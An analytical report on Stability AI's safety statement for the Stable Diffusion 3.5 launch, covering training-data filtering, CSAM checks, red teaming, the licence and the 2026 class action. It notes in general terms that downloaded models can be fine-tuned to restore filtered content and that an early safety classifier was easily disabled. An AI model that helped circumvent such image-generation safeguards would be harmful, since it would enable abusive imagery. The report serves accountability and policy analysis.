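# Stability AI's Safety Statement in the Stable Diffusion 3.5 Launch (October 2024)

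## The criticism of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5), a family of image generators, in October 2024. The announcement included three sentences under the heading "Our commitment to safety". SD3.5 followed Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3 Medium), whose launch on 12 June 2024 had gone badly. Users complained about malformed bodies and about the licence, and many blamed the malformed bodies on the company's efforts to make the model safe.

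### Open models and the people who modify them

Stability AI's best-known product is Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, which turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. The company and its research partners released the first version in August 2022. In a submission to the US Congress, Stability AI (2023) explained that it released its models openly so that outside developers could adapt them and build applications with them.

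A model like Stable Diffusion 3 Medium starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture that fits the prompt remains. Training mixes captioned images with noise and adjusts the network until it can estimate how to recover the image. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind the third generation of Stable Diffusion, uses a variant called rectified flow, which connects image and noise by a straight line. A straight path needs fewer steps than a curved one, so generation takes less computation. The network has no separate knowledge of anatomy, so its ability to draw elbows and knees comes from the pictures of people in its training data.

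Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in prompts. It can then refuse a prompt or check a picture before the customer sees it. A developer can also publish the weights, which lets anyone download them and run the model on their own computer, outside the developer's control. Stability AI both hosted SD3 Medium and published its weights.

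Open weights also allow fine-tuning, or training a released model further on new images to change what it can produce. One form that needs less computing power, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds a small set of new weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Hobbyists have used these methods to teach Stable Diffusion particular drawing styles, real people's faces and a great deal of pornography. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* attributes the model's dominance to this freedom and describes companies that grew up around earlier versions. Hobbyists share the results mainly on the website Civitai. Its founder and chief executive, Justin Maier, said that hobbyists had perhaps pushed the technology further than Stability AI had, despite the company's money.

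The company therefore owed much of its reach to people who paid it nothing. Stability AI (2026) counted more than 350 million downloads of Stable Diffusion models by August 2026, but downloads did not pay for research. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024), Stability AI was reportedly running out of cash and looking for a buyer in the weeks before SD3 Medium came out. Its founding chief executive, Emad Mostaque, had left in March, as had many of the researchers who created Stable Diffusion. A new release had to please the hobbyists and bring in some revenue.

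### Bodies in the grass

Stability AI's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* presented a two-billion-parameter model small enough to run on an ordinary PC. The company said the model had overcome the common difficulty image generators have with realistic hands and faces, and could follow long prompts about spatial relations and actions.

Users found nearly the opposite. The Stable Diffusion forum on Reddit filled with images of mangled hands and of women whose bodies were upside down. Creative Bloq's *Stable Diffusion 3 is a Lynchian nightmare fuel generator* describes figures with too many limbs and a model that struggled with basic prompts. People lying in grass became the standard example, and heise online's *Finally also with grass* still mentioned it in October. Such errors had once been normal for image generators, but by mid-2024 users had many fine-tuned models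 that mostly avoided them, and many users judged SD3 Medium worse than its predecessors.

Within a month, Stability AI's *License Update*, a post on the changes of 5 July, acknowledged that the model had not met the community's expectations. The company's own tests before release had rated it much better in most cases than SDXL, the open model of 2023, on detail, variety and fidelity to prompts, but they had evidently included too few images of people lying down.

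### Was the safety filter to blame?

Reddit users soon theorized that Stability AI had removed adult images from the training data for safety, and that a model trained on few images of naked bodies also draws clothed ones badly. They cited the launch post's emphasis on safety. Maier agreed, and added that the point was "not safety for us—safety for Stability AI", meaning protection from liability.

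The company did filter its data. 404 Media quotes the March paper, in which Esser and colleagues say they used detection software to filter explicit sexual content out of the training images before training at scale. Stability AI had good reason to do so. Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images scraped from the web, and in December 2023 404 Media reported that the collection contained more than a thousand verified instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Even without such images, a model that can draw both children and pornography may be able to combine them. Fortune (2022) reported that Mostaque had told users in 2022 that the company had to prevent the model from drawing one or the other.

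It is harder to establish whether the filtering damaged the anatomy. The best evidence that it did comes from Stability AI itself and concerns an older model. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), it had filtered the version 2.0 data for adult content, which "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users then had to work harder to get good pictures of people. For version 2.1, the company loosened the filter so that it removed fewer harmless images, then continued training version 2.0 on the resulting data, and anatomy and hands improved.

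This is a before-and-after comparison on the same line of models, and no one has one for SD3 Medium. It is confounded because, according to the post, version 2.1 also had more data and more training. It also supports a narrower claim than the one on Reddit. The company said the filter was so strict that it removed ordinary pictures of people along with the pornography. A model might do perfectly well without explicit images if the filter kept ordinary pictures, such as those of swimmers and sunbathers.

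Maier held the stronger view. He had said in December 2023 that filtering also made SDXL worse at drawing bodies, and that a model that never learned to render genitals would get fingers wrong too, because all of these depend on the same weights. This is a conjecture about how the network works, and he offered no test of it. Some users noticed that SD3 Medium improved when they put sexual terms in the negative prompt, the list of things a picture should not contain. The model may have learned to associate those words with malformed bodies, but this evidence is too odd to settle much. 404 Media could not confirm the theory, and Stability AI did not answer its request for comment.

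A later experiment, however, found no measurable loss of image quality from filtering unsafe images out of the training data. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) trained the same image model several times on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. One dataset had about eight million images, of which 1.2% were unsafe, and another was the same collection with the unsafe images removed. Each trained model produced 30,000 pictures from ordinary captions, and the researchers scored these for resemblance to real photographs, match with the caption and likely appeal to human viewers.

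The result is evidence against the idea that any safety filter must spoil a model, but it is weaker evidence about SD3 Medium. None of the three scores specifically measures anatomy, so a model could do well on all of them and still fail to draw a woman lying on a lawn correctly. The filter also removed only about one image in eighty, whereas the one Stability AI used in 2022 removed a large share of the images of people. Much of the training data also came from other image generators, which had already learned what bodies look like.

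In the July post, Stability AI explained that the faults mainly concerned "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set". This explanation is compatible with the users' theory, though people often contrast the two. The company did not say why the poses were rare. Perhaps nobody had collected enough pictures of them, or a filter had removed them, as had happened in 2022.

Hanno Basse, the company's chief technology officer, gave a different account when SD3.5 came out. He told VentureBeat that several "model and dataset choices" made for the large version of Stable Diffusion 3, with eight billion parameters, had not suited the smaller Medium. The March paper offers some support for this. Esser and colleagues found that performance improved predictably with size and that their largest models beat the leading competitors in human preference ratings. If the large model learned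 from similarly filtered data and did well, filtering alone cannot explain Medium's problems. But those ratings did not test anatomy, and size alone does not explain why users preferred older models that also ran on home computers. Basse said that the company had since changed both the architecture and the training of the Medium model, so the improvement in SD3.5 cannot show which change mattered.

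His phrase "dataset choices" could also cover filtering. Neither he nor the July post gave the number of pictures of people that the filter had removed, which would be the most helpful figure. On the evidence available, an overly strict filter is a plausible contributor to SD3 Medium's faults, and there is a precedent in the company's history, but nobody has shown that it was the main cause.

### The licence and Civitai's ban

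Hobbyists could in principle have largely fixed the model's bad anatomy by fine-tuning it on the missing images, but the licence made them reluctant to try.

Earlier models such as SDXL had permissive terms. In December 2023 Stability AI introduced paid memberships, including a $20-a-month tier for creators and small firms that wanted to run its core models commercially on their own machines. SD3 Medium had a similar arrangement. Research and other non-commercial use was free, but commercial use required what TNW (2024) called a "low-cost Creator License". According to The Decoder, this license started at $20 a month and was limited to companies with less than $1 million in yearly revenue, less than $1 million in investment raised, and fewer than one million monthly users. Larger companies needed an Enterprise license. The Creator License also reportedly capped output at 6,000 images a month,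 which was a strange limit for software that runs on the customer's own hardware.

On 17 June Civitai announced a temporary ban on all SD3 models and on models trained on images made with SD3. The ban stemmed from concern about the licence, which Maier read as giving Stability AI too much power over fine-tuned versions of SD3 and any other model with SD3 images in its training data. Generated images circulate widely, and a hobbyist who gathers images from the web may not know which program made them. Maier feared that Stability AI, which was financially weak, would get a new owner who would demand payment, and that creators would then have to take their models down or pay heavy fees.

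Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the image-generation company Invoke, had a related objection to the licence, which he understood to mean that people would not own the models they fine-tuned. Later in June he, Maier and the developer of ComfyUI, a popular interface for Stable Diffusion, announced the Open Model Initiative, a project to promote openly licensed alternatives. Stability AI risked losing developers whose work made its models useful.

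### The revision of 5 July

On 5 July, the company replaced the terms with a new Community License, which also covered SD3 Medium. Commercial use became free for people and businesses with annual revenue up to $1 million. The company dropped the monthly fee and the ceilings on investment and user numbers, and promised not to limit the number of images. Small commercial users still had to register, and anyone above the revenue threshold still needed an Enterprise license, even if none of the revenue came from Stability AI's models.

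Stability AI kept a restriction on training other models. Under its licence (Stability AI, 2024), nobody may use the company's models or their output "to create or improve any foundational generative AI model", apart from Stability AI's own models and their derivatives. A hobbyist can use SD3 pictures to fine-tune SD3, but a group cannot use them to build a new base model from scratch, which critics of the June licence were discussing.

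Civitai lifted its ban after the revision, on the understanding that Stability AI no longer claimed any control over models trained on SD3 images. But the licence still covers those models. Although the images themselves are exempt, its definition of "Derivative Works" includes any model derived from a Stability AI model "or the Model's output", with fine-tuned and LoRA models named as examples. The licence does resolve Keirsey's complaint by giving users ownership of the derivative works they create. Most hobbyists would also no longer have to pay in Maier's scenario, because they earn far less than $1 million. A company earning more than that would still need permission from Stability AI, which could refuse.

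In its July post, Stability AI promised never to ask people covered by the licence to delete their images or fine-tuned models unless they had broken the law, the licence or the company's use policy. The licence itself contains no such promise, which would matter to anyone worried about a future owner. The permission it grants is revocable, and users must delete their derivative works if the agreement ends.

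The post also promised a much improved model "in the coming weeks". The first SD3.5 models appeared on 22 October, more than three months later, and the new Medium followed a week after that. Heise online pointed out that the picture at the top of the announcement was meant to show that the model no longer had trouble generating people in grass.

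## What the October 2024 announcement said about safety

Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* addresses safety near the end, in a section of fewer than 60 words. The post opens with key takeaways about the models, the licence and the download sites, then covers performance and hardware. The safety section follows the licence summary and a heading about hosted services.

### The models

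The largest of the three models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, has 8.1 billion parameters and suits pictures of about one megapixel. Large Turbo is a distilled version, trained to reproduce the larger model's results with less computation, and needs only four steps to turn noise into a picture. Both came out on 22 October. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium followed on 29 October, with 2.5 billion parameters according to the post, though SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI releases next-gen open-source Stable Diffusion 3.5* (2024) gave 2.6 billion on launch day. Medium makes pictures of 0.25 to 2 megapixels and needs 9.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, not counting the text encoders, which convert the prompt into numbers.

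Stability AI published the weights on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. It also sold access through its own servers, and SiliconANGLE listed Replicate and Fireworks among the other services that ran the models. Releasing the models both ways makes any promise about misuse harder to keep, because the company controls only the version on its own servers.

### Belief, reasonable steps and a link

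Stability AI begins the safety section by saying it believes in "safe, responsible AI practices". It adds that it took "deliberate measures to ensure Integrity starts at the early stages of development". "Integrity" is the company's name for both its work on preventing harmful use and the team that does it. The post does not explain this, so a newcomer could easily take the word to mean honesty. The post also does not name any of the measures. "Early stages" most naturally refers to choosing and filtering training images, but it could also include planning.

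The company then claimed that it had taken, and was still taking, "reasonable steps to prevent the misuse" of SD3.5 "by bad actors". Whether a step is reasonable depends on how likely and how serious the misuse is, and on how burdensome the step would be, but the post includes no estimate of any of these. The claim is also only about effort, so it would be true even if the steps had mostly failed.

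The phrase "bad actors" narrows the claim further, to people who set out to make abusive images. An image generator can also do harm unintentionally, for instance by returning a sexual picture for an innocent prompt. It is also unclear what "continue to take" could mean for downloaded models. Stability AI can keep improving the filters on its own servers and enforce its licence, but it cannot alter copies of the weights that people already have. The sentence does not distinguish between use through the company's servers and use of downloaded models.

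The section ends by referring readers to the company's *Stable Safety* page. As of November 2026, that page describes filters on training data and, for hosted services, on prompts and outputs. The company can revise the page at any time, so the current text does not reliably show what it said in October 2024.

The statement contains no named safeguards, no test results and no risk threshold at which the company would have held the model back. Neither the statement nor the rest of the post mentions the Acceptable Use Policy (AUP), the list of prohibited uses that the licence makes binding. The post's licence summary explains that most people can use the models free of charge, and covers the revenue threshold and ownership of the images, but someone who read only the post would not learn that the company prohibited some uses. Stability AI had mentioned the AUP in July, when it explained the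 new licence.

### The wording since February

Much of the safety statement came from earlier announcements. Stability AI had published one version in February 2024, when it opened a waiting list for an early preview of Stable Diffusion 3, and another in June with SD3 Medium.

| | February: preview of Stable Diffusion 3 | June: release of SD3 Medium | October: release of SD3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
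| Length | Five sentences | Six sentences | Three sentences |
| Misuse | "reasonable steps" against "bad actors" | Same | Same |
| Start of the work | "when we begin training our model" | Same | "at the early stages of development" |
| Testing | Named as a stage, with no claim about tests done | "extensive internal and external testing" | Nothing |
| Safeguards | "numerous safeguards" | "numerous safeguards to prevent harms" | Nothing |
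| Collaboration | Researchers, experts and the community | Same | Nothing |
| Link to Stable Safety | No | Yes | Yes |

Stability AI edited the June post on 5 July, the day it changed the licence, and the October post on 29 October, when Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium came out. The June claim about testing predates the edit, because 404 Media quoted it while Civitai's ban was still in force. The October safety section is harder to date. SiliconANGLE quoted the post on launch day and PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) quoted it two days later, but neither quoted that section. The only substantive difference between the passages they quoted and the edited post is that Medium was still a week away, so the safety section probably stayed the same too.

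The words about Integrity replace an earlier sentence, which said that safety work began when training began and continued through testing, evaluation and deployment. The new wording may put the start slightly earlier, since a developer chooses its data before training. It leaves out the later stages and no longer mentions testing.

The model card for the large version, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large*, mentions structured evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. Stability AI could have mentioned these tests in the post but did not, so the omission does not show that it tested SD3.5 less than its predecessor.

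One possible reason is that the June wording had backfired, since Reddit users had cited it to support their theory about the filter. Stability AI had little to gain from drawing attention to its safeguards again when it launched the replacement. This is a guess, and an editor may simply have wanted a shorter post.

Whatever the reason, the change made the statement harder to question. "Extensive internal and external testing" is vague, but it implies that someone outside the company tested the model, so a journalist could ask who and what they found. The October text contains no comparable claim.

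Safety had also been more prominent in February, when Stability AI described the preview as a way to improve the model's "performance and safety ahead of an open release". This made safety part of the reason for holding back the weights. PetaPixel noted in *Stability AI Preview Next-Gen AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion 3* that the post focused on safety and gave almost no information about the training data. In October, the company explained a different delay in terms of quality.

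### An answer to the June critics

Stability AI admitted that SD3 Medium "didn't fully meet our standards or our communities' expectations". This went slightly further than its July post, in which it had conceded only that the model disappointed the community. However, the October announcement gave no cause for the shortcomings, which the company had blamed in July on gaps in the training set.

The company also wrote that, "instead of a quick fix", it had taken the time to develop the model further. In July it had promised a much improved version within weeks, so it was describing a missed target as a decision to be thorough. Both may be true, since the team could have planned a small repair and then found that it needed a larger one.

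The rest of Stability AI's response to criticism of SD3 Medium was less direct. PetaPixel took the picture of a woman on grass as a tongue-in-cheek reply to people who had mocked that model. Engadget's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 follows your prompts more closely* called the repeated praise for the new models' prompt adherence (their ability to draw what the user asked for) "likely no coincidence" either.

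The company gave most weight to customisation, which was what hobbyists cared about. It had added a technique called query-key normalization to the network. The image generator is a transformer, which builds each part of a picture using the other parts and the words of the prompt. It works out which of them matter by multiplying a list of numbers for that part, called a query, with similar lists for the others, called keys. If these numbers grow too large during training, a few matches outweigh the rest and training can become unstable. Normalization rescales the queries and keys before the network multiplies them. Hanno Basse, the chief technology officer, said in VentureBeat's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 debuts as Stability AI aims to improve open models* that the company had experimented with the method before but had never released a model with it. It made sense now, he said, "as we prioritized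 customization".

Stability AI acknowledged that this flexibility had drawbacks. The same prompt may produce very different pictures with a different seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. The company kept this variation on purpose, to preserve a wide range of knowledge and styles for people to build on. Vague prompts may also give less predictable results, and the pictures may vary in how attractive they are.

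The post has no comparable account of the safety measures' drawbacks. Users had complained in June that filtering made the model worse at rendering anatomy, and the company neither accepted nor denied this. It did not say whether or how it had changed the filter. Basse came a little closer to addressing the complaint when he told VentureBeat that better "dataset curation" had contributed to the improvement in prompt adherence. Curation could include a change to the filter, but it could equally mean discarding blurred photographs, and he did not elaborate.

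Making a model easier to fine-tune also makes it easier to misuse, because people can use fine-tuning to restore what the developer filtered out. Stability AI encouraged people to distribute and sell their fine-tuned models and LoRAs, but it did not mention in the safety section that others could alter the models in this way. Most fine-tuning is harmless, and the model card does apply the AUP to it. But Stability AI did not explain in the post that customisation, the feature it promoted most heavily, is also the one that most limits what it can do about bad actors.

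### Reception, and whether the brevity matters

The press largely ignored the safety section. SiliconANGLE, VentureBeat and PetaPixel covered the launch without discussing it, as did heise online after the Medium model came out. None of them reported a user reaction like the one in June, when the company's safety language became part of the dispute.

Engadget came closest to discussing safety, but it focused on a different passage, in which Stability AI listed the models' ability to depict people with varied skin tones and features without elaborate prompting as a strength. Engadget attributed this ability to "new filters", which the announcement does not mention, and hoped the models would be more sensitive to history than Google's Gemini. Earlier that year, Gemini had produced images of ethnically diverse Nazis, and Google had stopped it from generating people for about six months. Many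 developers would treat the fair depiction of people as a safety matter, but Stability AI presented it as a selling point.

Giving safety only three sentences can reasonably be defended, because a launch post is largely an advertisement with download links, and few readers expect a test report in one. Stability AI also gave a short summary of the licence instead of the full terms. The model card had more detail on safety, so it is a better starting point for a critic who wants to know what the company did.

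The defence would be stronger if the safety section led readers to that card. It points only to Stable Safety, which in its 2026 form is a general page about all the company's models. People who downloaded SD3.5 could find the card beside the weights, but it is no substitute for a full report. *Stable Diffusion*, an entry in the European Open Source AI Index's database of how open AI models are, describes the card as mainly information about running the model. The index assesses how well a card covers design, training and evaluation in general, so this is only indirect evidence about the card's coverage of safety.

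The statement's generality is a bigger problem than its length. A company could have truthfully published these sentences whether it had installed one crude filter or spent a year on testing. Because the weights were public, outsiders could have partly checked more specific claims. If Stability AI had written that it removed explicit images from the training data, for instance, anyone with a suitable computer could have looked for signs that it had not. Stability AI was not obliged to give such detail, but without it the safety section is very weak evidence that the company did anything in particular.

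By November 2024, Microsoft's Azure catalogue, where businesses choose models to build on, had an entry for the large version, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* (2024). Its "Responsible AI Considerations" section contains only the same three sentences as the launch post. Business customers have more use for specifics than readers of launch news, and it is harder to argue in a catalogue entry that the detail belongs elsewhere. The entry's only other information about safeguards is a reference to "filtered publicly available data" in a note on training data, with no details of what was filtered out.

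## The safety measures behind the statement

Stability AI gives more detail about its safety work in the SD3.5 model card, on its Stable Safety page and in a transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025. Some measures change the model's weights, so they reach everyone who downloads it. Others run on a server and don't affect people who run SD3.5 on their own computers.

### Filtering the training data

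In the transparency report, Stability AI names three sources of training data: publicly available material from the internet, data from partners, and synthetic data that its researchers generate. The company does not collect data from adult websites or the dark web. It filters the data with classifiers, programs that estimate whether a picture is "not suitable for work" (NSFW), which mostly means sexually explicit.

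Removing explicit images of adults also helps protect children, because a model that can generate both sexual content and children may combine them. Stability AI joined the *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* in April 2024, promising to keep adult sexual content separate from depictions of children in its training data. A perfect NSFW filter would do this automatically, but the company has not published how much its classifiers miss.

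Stability AI checked "a subset of our current training data" for CSAM itself by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from image files, with lists of hashes of known abuse images. The lists came from Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. The company found no matches.

How reassuring this is depends on the size of the subset, which the company did not give. Hash lists catch only images that someone has already identified, and such images are rare even in a bad dataset. In LAION-5B, about one image in five million was a verified instance. At that rate, a random check of ten million images would find two on average, and about one in seven such checks would find none.

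A zero can also reflect a less thorough search. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collected progress reports from companies that had made the same commitments. Google said that in 2025 it had found CSAM while preparing training datasets and had reported it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports.

Outsiders have little information for judging how strict the NSFW filter was. In the SD3.5 card, Stability AI writes that it tried to balance usefulness against preventing harm, and that it cannot guarantee the removal of all harmful content. The previous model's card, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, lists one billion images for the main training and another 33 million for later refinement, but the SD3.5 card gives no such figures. NVIDIA's catalogue page for Stability AI's large model marks the collection,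 labelling and quantity of the training data as "Undisclosed", and the European Open Source AI Index found no public training code.

Whatever the filter removed is also missing from the downloaded model. Fine-tuning can restore some of it, and the evidence on how easily is mixed. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites research in which careful selection of training data made models more resistant to later tampering, including hostile fine-tuning. But the developers of Wan, an open-weight video model, reported filtering out all inappropriate content, and *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexualised AI images and videos on the forum 4chan, reports that people can still fine-tune Wan to produce such material. Wan accounted for 66.5% of the videos in the study.

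These findings are compatible if filtering makes misuse harder but still feasible. A popular model attracts many people willing to do the extra work, and once one of them shares a fine-tuned version, others can use it without repeating that work.

### Red teaming

Stability AI writes in the SD3.5 card that it tested for "certain harms" through structured evaluations and red teaming, primarily in English. It does not name the harms or the testers, and it publishes no scores. It recommends that developers do their own testing and add safeguards suited to their products.

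Stability AI was more specific in the SD3 Medium card, where it described "internal and external" red teaming for severe harms such as child sexual abuse, extreme violence and gore, sexually explicit content and non-consensual nudity. The SD3.5 card does not mention children, although the company had promised six months earlier to include a child safety section in its model cards.

The transparency report makes up for some of this. According to the report, the company stress-tested all of its generative models for the ability to produce CSAM and other child sexual exploitation material, and found related issues in none of them. SD3.5 came out during the reporting period, so it should be among the models tested.

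The test was indirect because US federal law, as Meta told Portnoff and Simpson, prohibits creating or attempting to create CSAM, even to test a safety system. Testers instead used prompts about adult nudity and adult sexual activity as indicators of what a model might do with children. A model that cannot draw naked adults is unlikely to be able to draw abused children. It is less clear what Stability AI concluded when a model could draw naked adults. The 0% may mean that no model produced explicit pictures, or that some did and the company did not count this as an issue.

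The company also left out the number of models, the number of prompts and the standard for passing. Google, by contrast, told Portnoff and Simpson that it had developed more than 19,000 adversarial prompts for child safety and evaluated over 700,000 model responses in 2024, across text, images, video and audio. Academic researchers routinely publish such details. *T2ISafety* (2025), a safety benchmark for image generators, has about 70,000 prompts across 44 categories of risk and 68,000 generated images labelled by hand. A developer can evidently describe the scale of its testing without helping anyone misuse the model, though none of these figures is evidence about SD3.5.

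The best evidence in the transparency report is a red-teaming exercise on Stable Diffusion 3 that produced no CSAM. The Online CSEA Covert Intelligence Team, a British law enforcement unit, took part. This result is stronger evidence than an inference from pictures of adults. However, the company names Stable Diffusion 3, not 3.5, and it changed both the architecture and the training of the Medium model between the two. The exercise also took place before release, so it could not cover versions that users later fine-tuned.

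### Safety fine-tuning

Stability AI says that if red teaming reveals a harmful capability, it trains the model further to remove the concept before release. It uses ordinary fine-tuning and "safety LoRAs", which presumably steer the model away from unwanted content. The company does not specify which models needed this further training. In the SD3.5 model card, it mentions only "safety mitigations" intended to reduce the risk of certain harms.

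These mitigations may not reach people who download the model, depending on how Stability AI applied them. A safety LoRA merged into the published weights comes with the download, but one kept as a separate component on the company's servers does not. Stability AI has not explained which it did for SD3.5.

Even a merged LoRA is probably easier to undo than a gap in the training data, because the model has already learned the concept and further fine-tuning may bring it back. Safeguards that are separate from the model are weaker still. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 with a classifier to block explicit images, but people who downloaded the model could trivially disable the classifier.

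Kamachee and colleagues argue that the friction such safeguards add meaningfully reduces harm, even when perfect prevention is impossible. That seems right for someone acting on impulse with an unmodified model, but less so for an organised group that already exchanges modified ones.

### Filters on prompts and outputs

Stability AI has much more control over its hosted services. It screens prompt text, runs an NSFW classifier on uploaded images and videos, and checks the images against Thorn's database of known CSAM. On the Stable Safety page, it says it also filters outputs. Moderators review flagged material and a sample of the rest, and can warn users or close their accounts. Users can appeal, which matters because the filters sometimes block harmless requests, as Stability AI acknowledges on a help page.

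None of this applies to someone who runs the weights at home. Other companies that host SD3.5 can filter prompts and images, but they would have to build the safeguards themselves, and Stability AI only advises them to do so in the model card.

During the reporting year the company sent 13 reports to NCMEC, some of which may concern the same user. It received no user reports of CSAM-related violations. The 13 reports are a poor measure of how often people misuse Stable Diffusion, because they cover only what the company could detect on its own services. NCMEC's tip line received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, according to Kamachee and colleagues. That total includes other forms of exploitation, such as guides to grooming children, and does not show which models offenders used.

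The early history of image generators suggests that keeping a model on the developer's servers can help limit misuse. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and hosted it itself, with filters on prompts and outputs. Some researchers later got explicit pictures out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make intimate images of particular people. Versions of Stable Diffusion 1, released four months later with open weights, became effective tools for making such images. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had also filtered explicit images out of its training data, while Stable Diffusion 1's training data contained a substantial amount of them.

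### Provenance metadata

Provenance metadata is information attached to a file about where it came from. When Stability AI's hosted service generates an image, it records the model's name and version in the file, using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and seals the record with a cryptographic certificate. A social media platform that reads the record can then label the image as AI-generated. The record can also help police searching for children in danger, who need to know which pictures show real children.

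Stability AI acknowledges in its transparency report that it has not implemented provenance for its openly released models and that the area needs further work. In its child-safety commitments, however, the company had said it would include provenance "by default in any image or video that our models output". The same document also contains a softer promise to consider watermarking "as technically feasible", so the company could argue that it has not broken its word, but it has not yet met the stricter commitment as plainly worded.

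A watermark hidden in the picture is an alternative to metadata, but Stability AI found that the methods it tried reduced image quality. Metadata is easier to add than a watermark, though it is also easier to lose. Portnoff and Simpson point out that C2PA's designers did not have adversarial misuse in mind and that people can strip the metadata from a file. So even on the hosted service, the metadata mainly helps with users who have no reason to hide where a picture came from.

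### Who checks the company's account

Nearly all of this information comes from Stability AI. The April 2024 commitments included some outside reporting through Thorn, but Thorn let companies choose how to report. Some answered a survey, and a number of those also let Thorn list what they had yet to implement. Stability AI instead submitted a link to its own report, so Portnoff and Simpson have no entry for it under training data, stress-testing or provenance. Civitai and Invoke, whose chief executives had criticised the SD3 licence, did let Thorn list what they had yet to implement, and Thorn noted that neither had assessed whether its provenance methods would withstand deliberate misuse.

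Thorn's analysis would not have been an audit anyway. Portnoff and Simpson state that Thorn did not independently confirm or investigate any of the companies' claims, including those in the transparency reports it linked to.

Stability AI has also joined several child-protection bodies. It announced a partnership with the Internet Watch Foundation in July 2024, and Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* lists it among thirteen new members that year. Membership gives a company access to advice and shared tools but is not a test of any particular model.

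The company committed to publishing a transparency report every year from 2025. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a second one. A new report could be more informative, even without new tests, if it gave the size of the subset the company checked for CSAM and broke down the red-teaming results by model.

Studies of misuse offer another kind of check, but the model names they use can be misleading. *From Celebrities to Anyone* traces 42.4% of the sexualised images in its 4chan material to the "Stable Diffusion family", which it defines as Stable Diffusion and SDXL. It gives no separate figure for SD3.5. SDXL dates from 2023, so the result does show how long open weights remain in use.

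### The 2026 class action

The safety of those older models is now at issue in a US lawsuit. In March 2026 three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexual images of them as minors. In July their lawyers added two plaintiffs, whose claims concern xAI's chatbot Grok, and named Stability AI as a second defendant. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), the three original plaintiffs brought the claims against Stability AI. They allege that an app on the perpetrator's phone relied on the company's image-generation tools.

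Lieff Cabraser, one of the two law firms bringing the case, says the case seeks damages and a court order under federal and state law. One of the proposed nationwide classes would cover everyone whose real childhood images were turned into sexually explicit content with an app built on Stability AI's models.

CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* names the versions at issue as Stable Diffusion 1.0 and 2.0. The plaintiffs allege that Stability AI released 1.0 with open weights despite knowing that its training data included CSAM. They say the company introduced stronger protections in 2.0, then withdrew them because users disliked them. Neither the law firm's statement nor the press coverage connects the case to SD3.5 or identifies which version the application on the phone used.

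The alleged withdrawal is central to the case because it would mean that the company knew how to make a safer open model and chose not to. There is some support for the pattern in the findings of Kamachee and colleagues, as summarised by Michigan Public. People used version 2 much less than the models before and after it, and a later model produced a higher proportion of explicit content. But this is only an association, and users had an innocent reason to avoid version 2.0, which had trouble drawing people. The company said at the time that it loosened the filter to get back harmless pictures. The plaintiffs would have to show that this was not its only reason, or that it went further in later models.

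Stability AI told NPR that it was "categorically wrong" to suggest safety was not a top priority. It said it had implemented robust safeguards and worked with civil society groups and other companies to strengthen them. For a downloaded model, only safeguards in the weights could have made a difference, and the complaint focuses on these "model-level safeguards". No court appears to have ruled on the claims against Stability AI by early December 2026.

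## The licence and the Acceptable Use Policy

The Community License limits what people who download SD3.5 may do with it, but most of the rules on harmful use are in the Acceptable Use Policy, which Stability AI can rewrite at any time. In July 2025, nine months after the launch, the company changed the policy to prohibit sexually explicit content, even for people who had already downloaded the model.

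### How the policy binds people who download the model

To download the large model from Hugging Face, a user has to give contact details and agree to the licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index. Stability AI also treats anyone who uses or distributes any part of the model as having accepted the terms, even someone who copied the files from a friend. A court might not agree if that person had never seen the terms. Stability AI therefore requires anyone who passes the model on to include a copy of the licence, so that recipients are more likely to see it.

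The licence requires users to follow the AUP, which it "incorporates by reference", making the policy part of the contract. It defines the AUP as the policy at a particular web address, "as may be updated from time to time". Users must therefore follow the current version, and the licence does not require the company to tell them when it changes. An earlier research licence (Stability AI, 2023) had the same wording and address.

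The duty covers the original model, fine-tuned versions, LoRAs and the pictures people make with any of them. Users must also follow the "Documentation", which includes any written information from the company about its models. Klyman (2024) studied 30 AI developers' policies in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* and points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences generally do not refer to them. Stability AI's definition of "Documentation" seems broad enough to include the SD3.5 model card, though most of the card is advice.

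If a user breaches any term, Stability AI may terminate the licence without warning or a chance to fix the breach. The user must then stop using the model and delete it, along with any fine-tuned versions and LoRAs, but does not have to delete pictures made with them. If the breach leads a third party to sue Stability AI, the user must also compensate the company.

### A legal duty without a technical control

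Stability AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which apply to hosted services, allow the company to suspend or close an account without advance notice and to remove, for any reason, a LoRA that a user has shared there.

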